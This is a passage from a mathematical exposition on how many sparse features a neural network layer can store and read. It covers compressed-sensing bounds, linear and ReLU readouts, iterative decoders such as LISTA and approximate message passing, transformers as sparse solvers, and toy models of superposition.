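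Oymak and Tropp prove that this smallest factor σ is also universal across their class of matrices, so both the threshold and the stability of recovery carry over from one matrix in the class to another. The largest factor by which W can stretch a vector in a given set is not universal. Restricted isometry bounds both factors, which is one reason it is a less natural guide to the transition.

Weakly active features have a similar effect to noise. The threshold depends on the number of nonzero entries, however small they are, so exact recovery is impossible at this level of undersampling if all features are slightly active. We can still treat the weak part as noise and try to recover the strong part. Suppose 64 features have the value 1 and the other 65,472 have the value 0.01. With random unit directions, the weak features together add a vector of length about 2.6 to the activations. The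 error bound is then about 8.3, which is too large to be useful because the strong part only has length 8. If the weak values are 0.001 instead, the bound falls to 0.83.

Universality is also weaker with noise. Cancelling U and Σ in W = UΣV applies the same transformation to the noise, making it stronger in some directions than in others. Abbara and colleagues point out that the optimal error therefore depends on the kind of matrix, although the differences vanish as the noise tends to zero. So even if two dictionaries have the same noiseless threshold, features can be read more accurately from noisy activations with one than with the other. A dictionary with some very small singular values loses the most information in the corresponding directions.

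## Reading features in one step: what a single layer can recover

In the example layer, basis pursuit with random directions typically recovers up to about 673 active features, but it has to solve a linear program for each input. A neuron in the next layer does far less. It takes one inner product with the activations h, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinearity σ such as ReLU:

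output = σ(⟨b, h⟩ + c).

Training fixes the weights b and the bias c, so the neuron cannot adapt them to whichever features are active on a given input.

Suppose that a neuron uses weights bᵢ to read feature i. Substituting h = Wx gives

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Positive interference can make an inactive feature look active, and negative interference can hide an active one. Shi and colleagues add a third term for any part of the activations that no feature explains.

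Many networks rescale h to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. Vompa points out that this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the bias is not rescaled, so in the original units a fixed bias acts as a higher threshold on inputs with longer activation vectors, which usually have more active features.

A layer can also individually read only as many features as it has neurons. If the layer after the example layer has 4,096 neurons, it can read at most 4,096 of the 65,536 features this way. Garg and colleagues infer that later layers must do more than extract single features. Their theorems concern whether each feature is available to any neuron that might use it.

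### Order k² log n dimensions are enough

Garg and colleagues ask how large m must be for a dictionary W and reading directions b₁, …, bₙ to exist with

|⟨bᵢ, Wx⟩ − xᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse x with entries between −1 and 1. The same reading directions must work for all these inputs. Since W and the reading directions can be chosen freely, the answer describes the best possible layer, not a trained one.

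We can show that order k² log n dimensions suffice by choosing the entries of W independently to be ±1/√m, with each sign equally likely, and reading each feature along its own direction, so that bᵢ = wᵢ. Every direction has length exactly 1, so the signal is xᵢ. As before, it is enough for all overlaps to be below ε/k.

The inner product of two columns is an average of m random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it is large:

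P(|⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−mμ²/2).

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most n² exp(−mμ²/2). With μ = ε/k, this is at most δ whenever

m ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)).

The square appears because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√m.

For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with m, but the exponent falls as 1/k². With 4,096 dimensions, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows about 6 × 10²⁶ features if two are active at a time, about 900,000 if four are active, and about 2,800 if five are active, which is fewer than the layer has dimensions. For the example layer's 65,536 features, the formula therefore allows up to four to be active at a time. The estimate μ ≈ 0.104 for random directions gives the same number, because kμ must stay below 0.5. At the Welch value of 0.0151, the lower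 limit on coherence, the argument allows at most 33 active features.

If features are either on or off, an error below 0.5 is enough to tell which are on with a threshold at one half. Choosing the threshold freely helps slightly. An absent feature reads at most kμ and an active one at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, so a threshold between them exists if (2k − 1)μ < 1. This is the same coherence condition that guaranteed exact recovery by basis pursuit. Using only pairwise overlaps, we can therefore guarantee recovery of as many on-or-off features with a one-step readout as with basis pursuit. Showing that basis pursuit is more powerful requires a better analysis.

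### Storing directions and reading directions

The construction reads each feature along the direction that stores it, but this isn't necessary. Take w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The reading directions b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly, because b₁ is perpendicular to w₂ and b₂ is perpendicular to w₁. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and the other features' storing directions.

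With more features than dimensions, the interference cannot vanish for every pair, but storing and reading directions can still differ greatly. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, a* and b*, and set

wᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

The inner product ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is then close to ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, so the readout still works with on the order of k² log n dimensions for any fixed λ. With λ = 3, the cosine between any two storing directions is about 0.9, while the cosine between a feature's storing and reading directions is only about 0.1. A coherence of 0.9 guarantees recovery of only one active feature, although a linear readout can recover many more. Large overlaps between a trained network's feature directions therefore do not prove that the next layer will misread them.

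With λ = 3, the storing and reading vectors in this arrangement both have length about 3.2, and longer reading vectors amplify noise. Garg and colleagues prove that if all storing and reading vectors have length at most 1 and ε is close to zero, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. The distinction between storing and reading directions also matters for sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to read features and another to reconstruct activations. The two sets can legitimately differ, though researchers have disagreed about which one contains a feature's "true" direction.

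### Why order k² is nearly necessary

A lower bound is harder to prove when the reading directions can be chosen freely. The Welch bound shows that some storing directions must overlap, but this causes no error if the reading directions avoid the overlap. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the matrix R = BᵀW, where the columns of B are the reading directions. The entries of R are the inner products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩, and its rank is at most m.

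If the readout meets its error target, the diagonal entry of R for feature i must be within ε of 1, because feature i can be active alone. The entries in row i for any k other features must sum to less than ε in magnitude, because those features can all be active together at value 1. The proof shows that when m is too small, some row has at least 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in magnitude. At least k of these have the same sign, so activating k of the corresponding features at value 1 produces interference greater than ε, which contradicts the error target.

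The large entries come from a theorem that Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, presents with several applications. Let M be an N-by-N matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most η in magnitude, where 1/√N ≤ η < 1/2. Then

rank(M) ≥ c ln N / (η² ln(1/η))

for some constant c > 0.

The proof begins with the calculation behind the Welch bound, which shows that the squared entries of a symmetric M of rank d sum to at least N²/d. They also sum to at most N + N(N − 1)η², so d ≥ N/(1 + (N − 1)η²).

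For large N, this estimate is only about 1/η². To gain the logarithm, Alon raises every entry of M to a power q. The diagonal entries remain 1 and the others shrink to at most η^q. The rank can grow to at most the binomial coefficient C(d + q − 1, q), because entrywise products of q vectors from a basis of the old row space span the new rows. If q is about ln N/(2 ln(1/η)), then η^q is about 1/√N, so by the first estimate the new matrix has rank at least about N/2. Combining this with the upper bound on the rank gives d at least of order q/η², which is the theorem.

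Applying the theorem to all of R would guarantee only one large entry. Garg and colleagues instead apply it to every principal submatrix of R with r = n/(4k + 1) rows, formed by keeping the same r features as rows and columns. If m is below a constant times (k²/log k) log(n/k), every group of r features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k in at least one direction.

We can draw a graph with one vertex per feature and an edge between each such pair. Every group of r vertices contains an edge, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 edges. Each edge accounts for at least one large entry of R. Since R has n rows, some row contains at least n/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k large entries, which gives the contradiction.

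The number of dimensions must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), with a constant that depends on ε. Order k² log n dimensions are enough, so the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. Basis pursuit needs order k log(n/k) dimensions, so reading features linearly needs nearly k times as many if it must work for every input.

The theorem requires ε > √5 k^(3/2)/√n so that the submatrices are large enough for Alon's result. Garg and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they are mainly interested in k of order log n. In the example layer with ε = 0.5, the theorem covers at most 14 active features. Its constant is also unspecified, so it gives no numerical limit for a layer of this size.

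Alon's first estimate does give a number. Let ε = 0.5 and divide each row of R by its diagonal entry, which is greater than 0.5. The k largest positive off-diagonal entries in a row then sum to less than 1, and so do the magnitudes of the k largest negative ones. For k up to √n, the squares of all off-diagonal entries in the row therefore sum to at most 1 + n/k². Including the diagonal, the squared entries of the whole matrix sum to at most n(2 + n/k²). The first estimate also holds for matrices that are not symmetric, so

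m ≥ n² / (n(2 + n/k²)) = n/(2 + n/k²).

For n = 65,536 and k = 69, the right side is about 4,157, which is more than the layer's 4,096 dimensions. So no choice of storing and reading directions can keep the error below 0.5 on every input with up to 69 active features. When k² is much smaller than n, the inequality reduces to roughly m ≥ k², so the quadratic growth does not depend on the harder part of the proof.

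Adding a bias and an activation function does not avoid this growth. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1 and require only that each reading exceed a threshold exactly when its feature is active. For k < √n, they prove that this also takes order (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so it cannot separate active and inactive cases whose readings already overlap. In the example layer, the elementary calculation for threshold readers rules out 70 active features instead of 69.

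### A given input instead of every input

The lower bound is for the worst combination of active features. For a given combination, much of the interference usually cancels. Vompa analyses a given combination when the feature directions are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere and each feature is read along its own direction.

Fix a support of size k and values of magnitude at most 1, then draw the dictionary. Given wᵢ, its inner products with the active features' directions are independent, have mean zero and have variance 1/m. Vompa bounds their moments to show that the interference Iᵢ in feature i's reading satisfies

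P(|Iᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−mt²/(2k)).

Adding this probability over all n features shows that, without noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This is order k log n instead of k² log n. For the example layer with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 16.39, so k can be at most 1,024/32.8 ≈ 31.2, or 31 active features.

The estimate is slightly conservative. Vompa tested a normal approximation against simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials at each setting, and found that the approximation predicted failure rates closely when failures were rare. For the example layer, it allows about 37 active features.

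When there is noise, Vompa reserves a fraction α of the permitted error for the noise, which leaves (1 − α)ε for interference. Reserving half lowers the permitted number of active features from 31 to seven. This split is also conservative, because interference and independent noise seldom reach their limits together and their variances add. Weakly active features matter little because their contributions to the variance also add, giving a total of at most Σⱼ xⱼ²/m. With 64 features at value 1, raising all the others from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation of the interference only from 0.125 to about 0.131.

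The results of Garg and colleagues and of Vompa are compatible because they choose the dictionary and the input in opposite orders. Garg and colleagues require one dictionary that works for every sparse input. Vompa fixes the support first and shows that most dictionaries work for it, though each dictionary may fail on some other support.

The missing factor of k reappears if Vompa's calculation has to cover every support. The interference is linear in each feature value, so its worst case has values of ±1. There are at most (2en/k)ᵏ choices of support and signs, and adding the failure probabilities over all of them gives the sufficient condition

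m ≥ (2k/ε²)(ln(2n/δ) + k ln(2en/k)).

The second term in the brackets grows with k, which restores the quadratic growth. Under this condition, the example layer can have only six active features, compared with 31 for a given support.

| Readout in the example layer, error below 0.5 | Inputs covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, coherence argument | all | 4 |
| Random directions, all supports counted (99%) | all | 6 |
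| Directions at the Welch value, coherence argument | all | at most 33 |
| Any storing and reading directions | all | fewer than 69 |
| Random directions, Vompa's bound (99%) | one given support | 31 |

Anyone who knows the dictionary can easily construct a support on which a readout that is reliable on ordinary inputs fails badly. One way is to choose an absent feature and activate, at value 1, the 31 features whose directions overlap most with its own. In a random dictionary of this size, these overlaps average about 0.056, so the readout for the absent feature is about 1.7.

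Vompa's proof excludes this case by assuming that the support and feature values are independent of the dictionary. As with the Donoho–Tanner threshold, a random dictionary drawn in advance meets this assumption, but a trained one may not. Training could reduce interference by separating features that often occur together, or increase it by aligning them. Vompa therefore calls the connection to actual language models speculative.

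A trained network's readers also need not match the ideal ones. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) treats a language model's implicit reading as a perturbed version of the linear readout that Garg and colleagues study. It argues that the perturbation causes the largest errors when the active features have highly correlated encodings. One reason is that aligned directions produce a longer activation vector. The sum of 64 perpendicular unit vectors has length 8, while the sum of 64 nearly parallel ones has length almost 64, so the same error in the reading direction can have up to eight times the effect.

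### What a ReLU adds

The theorem for threshold readers might suggest that nonlinearity contributes little to a one-step readout. An example from Shi and colleagues shows that it can make a large difference to the average error. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single dimension stores them with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂.

The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, h is zero and the decoder misses both, which happens with probability p². Accuracy can be measured by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

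R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is about 0.89 when p = 0.1 and 0.999 when p = 0.001, and it tends to 1 as p falls to zero.

The best linear prediction of x₁ is p + h/2. The two features contribute equally and independently to h, so h has twice the variance of x₁, and this prediction explains exactly half the variance of x₁ at every density. When only feature 2 is active, the prediction for feature 1 is about −1/2 instead of 0, and making both features rarer does not change the size of this error relative to their variance. The ReLU removes this error by setting negative readings to zero. But for p above 1/3, where the features are often active together, this ReLU decoder does worse than the linear one.

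The value 1/2 is an instance of a general limit. For uncorrelated features with equal variance v, the total expected squared error of a linear decoder is at least v times the sum of the squared entries of BᵀW − I, where I is the n-by-n identity matrix. Shi and colleagues show that this sum is at least n − m, because BᵀW has rank at most m. The average R² over all features is therefore at most m/n, however sparse the features are. In the example layer, it is at most 1/16.

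Individual readings can be accurate despite this limit because R² compares errors with a feature's variance, which is tiny for a rare feature. With 64 active features, each reading has an interference variance of about 1/64, sixteen times the variance of a feature that is active on about one input in a thousand. If the directions are spread evenly, so that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the linear decoder with the lowest average error multiplies every reading by 1/16. This suppresses the interference on inactive features, but it also shrinks the reading of an active feature with value 1 to about 1/16.

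A ReLU with a bias can suppress the interference without shrinking the active features so severely. For on-or-off features in the random dictionary, consider the readout

ReLU(2⟨wᵢ, h⟩ − 1).

The readout returns 0 for any inner product up to 0.5 and 1 when the inner product is 1. With exactly 64 active features, a normal approximation gives an average R² of about 0.94, compared with the linear limit of 1/16. Nearly all the remaining error comes from active features, because the readout doubles their interference. The improvement requires no change to the dictionary, so a low R² for a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent from the activations or hard for the next layer to use.

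The same readout still makes occasional mistakes on inactive features. Interference above 0.5 is four standard deviations out, so it is rare for any one feature, but with 65,472 inactive features it produces about two false detections per input. A single neuron cannot correct them because it has no estimate of which other features are active. A later layer with access to the first estimates could subtract their predicted contribution from h and read the remainder. Iterative decoders use this method to approach the larger k that basis pursuit can recover.

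## Iterative decoding and how much of it network depth can provide

A neural network's limited depth restricts iterative decoding of its features but does not necessarily rule it out. Accurate recovery requires correcting an estimate repeatedly, and one layer performs at most one correction. A forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output, has a fixed number of layers, and those layers also have to do the rest of the network's work. Each of these premises is roughly true, but how much they limit a network depends on how many corrections it needs, how much computation each one takes, and whether it needs the feature values at all.

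### Soft and hard thresholding

Iterative soft thresholding solves the LASSO by repeating one update. From the current estimate x⁽ᵗ⁾, it computes the residual h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾, which is the part of the activations that the estimate does not explain. It then adds a fraction of the residual's inner product with each feature direction and shrinks the result:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = S_{λ/L}(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + (1/L) Wᵀ(h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾)).

Here S_θ soft-thresholds each entry at θ, λ is the LASSO penalty, and L is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. If the iteration starts from zero, the first update is a one-step readout.

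The example of three directions at 120° shows what the later updates add. For x = (1, 0.4, 0), the one-step readout lost the second feature. Here L = 3/2, and we use λ = 0.03. We also set negative entries to zero because the features are nonnegative.

| Step | Inner products with the residual | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, −0.100, −0.700) | (0.513, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.287, 0.157, −0.443) | (0.684, 0.084, 0) |
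| 3 | (0.158, 0.158, −0.316) | (0.770, 0.170, 0) |
| Limit | (0.030, 0.030, −0.060) | (0.940, 0.340, 0) |

In the first step, interference of −0.5 from feature 1 outweighs feature 2's own value of 0.4. The estimate then accounts for about half of feature 1, which removes about half of the interference and makes feature 2's inner product positive. From there, each step removes a third of the remaining distance to the limit. The penalty makes the limit 0.06 too low for both features.

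Larger dictionaries need smaller steps. With random directions in the example layer, L is about 25, so the first update raises an active feature from 0 to only about 1/25 of its value. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the general convergence guarantee as sublinear. For methods of this kind, the error bound after K steps typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/K.

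Iterative hard thresholding replaces the shrinking with a selection:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = H(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + κWᵀ(h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾)),

where κ is a step size and H leaves the largest entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the LASSO's bias but needs a rule for how many entries to keep. One option is to keep exactly k. Maleki and Donoho instead kept the entries above a multiple, typically two to four, of the estimated standard deviation of the interference. In their tests, they ran both methods for 300 steps, whereas the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 12 layers.

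### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing needs far fewer steps when W is random. Its update, from *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009), is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = S(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Wᵀz⁽ᵗ⁾), z⁽ᵗ⁾ = h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾ + (kₜ/m) z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾,

where kₜ is the number of nonzero entries in x⁽ᵗ⁾. Apart from the full step size, the only difference from soft thresholding is the last term, which adds back a fraction of the previous residual. *Statistical Estimation* (2014) calls it a memory term and notes that physicists know a similar correction as the Onsager term.

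The memory term corrects for the previous residual's effect on Wx⁽ᵗ⁾. Each entry z_a of that residual added W_{ai}z_a to the estimate of every feature i, and only the kₜ features above the threshold pass this contribution on. When W maps the new estimate back to the activations, each of those features returns W_{ai}²z_a to dimension a. Since W_{ai}² averages 1/m, Wx⁽ᵗ⁾ contains about (kₜ/m)z_a left over from the previous step. Subtracting Wx⁽ᵗ⁾ would subtract this amount too, so the memory term adds it back.

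With the echo gone, the vector x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Wᵀz⁽ᵗ⁾ behaves like the true x plus independent Gaussian noise of some standard deviation σₜ. One number then describes the progress of the whole algorithm. If the threshold is τσₜ and h contains no noise,

σₜ₊₁² = (n/m) · E[(S_{τσₜ}(X + σₜg) − X)²],

where X is a randomly chosen feature value and g is standard normal. This recursion is called state evolution. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, proved that it is exact in the limit of large systems when W has independent Gaussian entries.

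State evolution also gives the Donoho–Tanner curve. Whatever the feature values, the expectation is at most σₜ² times

p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p) E[(|g| − τ)₊²],

the expression whose minimum over τ gave the critical m/n. If m/n exceeds that minimum, every step multiplies σₜ² by a factor below one and the error tends to zero. If m/n is smaller, the error cannot reach zero. Once σₜ is tiny, every nonzero feature value is large by comparison, the bound becomes an equality, and the error starts to grow again.

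We can also use the same factor to calculate how many steps a decoder needs. In the example layer with random directions and active values of 1, the interference in a one-step readout has standard deviation σ₀ = √(k/m).

| Active features | σ₀ | Factor on σₜ² per step, at most | Steps until σₜ is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 600 | 0.38 | 0.91 | about 80 |
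| 673 | 0.41 | 1 | no guarantee |

For 64 on-or-off features, a single correction reduces the standard deviation from 0.125 to at most 0.048. A threshold of 0.5 is then more than ten standard deviations away, which nearly eliminates the one-step readout's two false detections per input. A network's fixed depth therefore prevents it from decoding close to the curve, but it could still decode many more active features than one step can. An eleven-step decoder could handle 300 active features, compared with about 31 to 37 for a one-step readout that keeps errors below 0.5. These estimates assume random directions and well-chosen thresholds, and they apply to typical inputs, not all inputs.

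### Unrolling the iteration into layers

We can rewrite the soft-thresholding update as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = S_{λ/L}((1/L)Wᵀh + (I − (1/L)WᵀW)x⁽ᵗ⁾).

This is a linear map of h and x⁽ᵗ⁾ followed by a pointwise nonlinearity, which two ReLUs can implement as S_θ(a) = ReLU(a − θ) − ReLU(−a − θ). So K updates make a network of K layers, provided that every layer also receives h. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun used this in 2010 to build LISTA, or learned iterative soft thresholding, which trains the matrices and thresholds instead of computing them from W. A later variant, LISTA-CP, retains the residual and learns one matrix Dₜ and one threshold per layer:

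x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = S_{θₜ}(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Dₜᵀ(h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾)).

Its developers proved that, under conditions on W, suitable weights give linear convergence, which means that each layer reduces the error by at least a fixed factor. A short calculation shows where such a rate comes from. Suppose the diagonal entries of DₜᵀW are 1 and the others are at most μ in magnitude. Let e be the total absolute error of the current estimate, and set the threshold to μe. Interference on an inactive feature cannot exceed μe, so inactive features stay at zero. For an active feature, the new error is at most the interference from the other active features plus the threshold. Summing over the k active features gives

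new total error ≤ (2k − 1)μ · e.

The factor is below one exactly when (2k − 1)μ < 1, the coherence condition that also guarantees recovery by basis pursuit. For random directions in the example layer, μ = 0.104, so with three active features the factor is 0.52 and ten layers reduce the error about 700-fold.

Training Dₜ can lower μ, but not below the Welch bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that this bound still applies when the reading directions differ from the storing directions, as long as each feature's own reading has gain 1. In the example layer the bound is 0.0151, so the argument from μ covers at most 33 active features for any choice of Dₜ. State evolution suggests that iteration works for many more on typical inputs.

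LISTA's weights must match one particular W. This is a drawback in signal processing, but a trained network has a fixed dictionary and could in principle learn weights to suit it. The greater difficulty is that each layer of LISTA holds a separate estimate for all n features, which takes at least 65,536 neurons in the example layer, sixteen times its number of dimensions. Each Dₜ contains about 268 million weights. A network that compressed the estimate back into m dimensions between steps would bring back the interference it had just removed.

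### Transformers as sparse solvers

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can implement a LISTA-type algorithm. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. In their construction, the prompt lists the rows of W together with the corresponding measurements. Attention computes the correction and the MLP applies the soft threshold, so that one transformer layer performs

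x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = S_{θₜ}(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Mₜ Wᵀ(h − Wx⁽ᵗ⁾)/(2m + 1)).

The transformer stores the matrix Mₜ in its weights but gets W from the prompt, so unlike LISTA, it can handle a new W without retraining. For random W, the error after K layers is at most a constant times e^(−αK) with high probability, where α > 0 depends on the size of the problem.

Vompa infers from this result that transformers can decode nonlinearly, and that language models could therefore pack features more densely than a one-step readout can resolve. The proof gives this only limited support. It assumes that the number of measurements m is at least of order k² log n, the same growth that sufficed for a linear readout on every input, so it doesn't establish recovery at the k log(n/k) rate. The activation vector at each position has 2n + 2 entries, more than twice the number of features, and stores the estimate with one entry per feature.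 The prompt also contains the matrix explicitly, whereas a language model's feature directions are implicit in its weights.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on small problems with 20 features, three of them active, and ten measurements. When W varied between problems, a 12-layer GPT-2 model predicted a further measurement most accurately, followed by a smaller transformer built like the one in the proof. Both outperformed 12 steps of iterative soft thresholding. LISTA performed about as well as the smaller transformer on the matrix it was trained on, but very poorly on others. Training can therefore produce a good sparse solver, but the experiments measured prediction error, so they do not establish that the trained layers perform the updates in the proof.

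### Computing without recovering every value

All these decoders are designed to produce the full list x, but a network usually needs only functions of the features, such as whether a text is in French and also mentions Paris. For two features that are each 0 or 1, one neuron can compute this conjunction as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that one layer can compute the conjunctions of all pairs of n features without a neuron for each pair. Each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives their conjunction. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but this is rare when few features are active, and averaging reduces its effect. For a fixed number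 of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n, or as about √n times such a power if the inputs are already in superposition.

The saving appears only in very large networks. For inputs not in superposition, Shi and colleagues give a width of order log⁸ n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, that width is about 4.3 billion neurons for the example layer's 65,536 features, or about twice the number of feature pairs.

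Some accuracy is still necessary. Hänni and colleagues prove that even if a threshold perfectly separates the active and inactive cases of each of two features, there may be no MLP layer that makes their conjunction separable. This happens when the gap between the active and inactive cases is tiny compared with the variation within them. Errors also accumulate, because each layer computes from the previous layer's imperfect output.

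Their remedy is an error-correction layer, which cleans up the encoding without listing the features. It assigns each feature a sparse random pattern of 1s and −1s across the neurons. With 15 active features in the example layer, each pattern would involve about 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. An m-by-m matrix maps the old encoding to the new patterns, and a staircase function built from ReLUs then rounds every entry to the nearest integer between −2 and 2. If the interference has moved each entry by less than 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The staircase takes eight ReLUs per dimension, or 32,768 in the example layer, which does not grow with n.

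Unlike residual correction, this operation never compares an estimate with the original activations. It works because the features are on or off. Rounding would destroy the information in continuously varying values. The guarantee is asymptotic. With 15 active features in the example layer, it requires initial reading errors below about 0.016 times an unspecified logarithmic factor, while interference between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

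Hänni and colleagues construct a network that imitates a logical circuit of n gates per layer by alternating computation with correction. The network needs about n^(2/3)k² neurons per layer, up to logarithmic factors, and twice the circuit's depth. It succeeds on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. A network can therefore decode between steps of its other work, using one extra layer for each layer of computation. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

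Recovery theorems do not capture the limits on computation. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) derived one such limit by counting the bits in a network's weights. If an architecture can be set up to compute any chosen list of N conjunctions in any order, its weights must be able to specify any of N! orders, which takes log₂ N! bits, or roughly N log₂ N. A fixed number of m-by-m matrices with limited precision stores at most a constant multiple of m² bits, so N can be at most of order m²/log m. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

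For a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights, the count gives about 12 million outputs, while about 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly orthogonal directions fit in 4,096 dimensions. A layer can therefore hold far more features than the next layer can be set up to compute. This limit applies to an architecture that must accommodate every ordering. A particular function may need fewer weights, which is why the all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict the limit.

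### What training has produced

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues review a disagreement over whether even a very small network learns to compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, and they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

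Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a connection that carried the input past the hidden neurons. This connection had changed the task from computing ReLU(x) to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the features. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs, and they did not work out the full mechanism.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the connection and changed the training objective. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons,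 the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition, although its outputs are on average about 19 per cent too small.

Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the objective in 400 small networks. For each network, they calculated the number of active features at which, in the worst case, a linear readout with a threshold can no longer read every feature reliably. With squared error, this number fell to 1. With the fourth power of the error, it rose with width to about 10.5 at 400 neurons, which was close to the 10.8 they had predicted before training the widest networks but only 18 per cent higher than for an untrained code.

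The original claim was therefore wrong about the network that prompted it, but training with a different objective can produce shared computation. Language models are trained to predict the next word, which differs from both objectives, so it is unclear which case they resemble more. The networks in this exchange also have only one hidden layer, so they cannot show whether training produces repeated correction.

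There is little evidence from trained language models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found plateaus around GPT-2 small's activation vectors, where small changes to the activations barely affect the output. Rounding would produce such plateaus, and Hänni and colleagues cite them as weak evidence of error correction. Other thresholds and saturating functions could also produce them, and plateaus don't indicate whether a layer has estimated some features and subtracted their interference from others.

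None of these studies demonstrates residual correction inside a trained language model. A convincing demonstration would start with a feature that is falsely read as active in an early layer and correctly read as inactive in a later one. Blocking the later layer's access to the features that caused the interference should then bring the false reading back.

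## Features per dimension in toy networks, set against the recovery bounds

Researchers can't count the features per dimension in a trained language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers generate the features themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and argued that the lower bounds of compressed sensing limit how many features they can hold. The networks hold fewer features per dimension than basis pursuit could recover, but the two counts are based on different standards of success.

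### The ReLU toy model

An input x has n features. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses x to m dimensions and tries to reproduce it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

It therefore reads each feature along that feature's own direction and adds a trainable bias. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

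Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets the price of errors on feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best network represents the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. Inputs with a single active feature show what the ReLU changes. If that feature has the value 1, the loss summed over all n such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)².

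The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the error from interference. With zero bias, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. A negative bias also removes false readings from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readings of active features.

In the simplest demonstration, a network has two dimensions in which to store five features of different importance. When the features are dense, it stores only the two most important, along perpendicular directions. At a density of 20 per cent, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10 per cent, it stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

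### The argument for a cap

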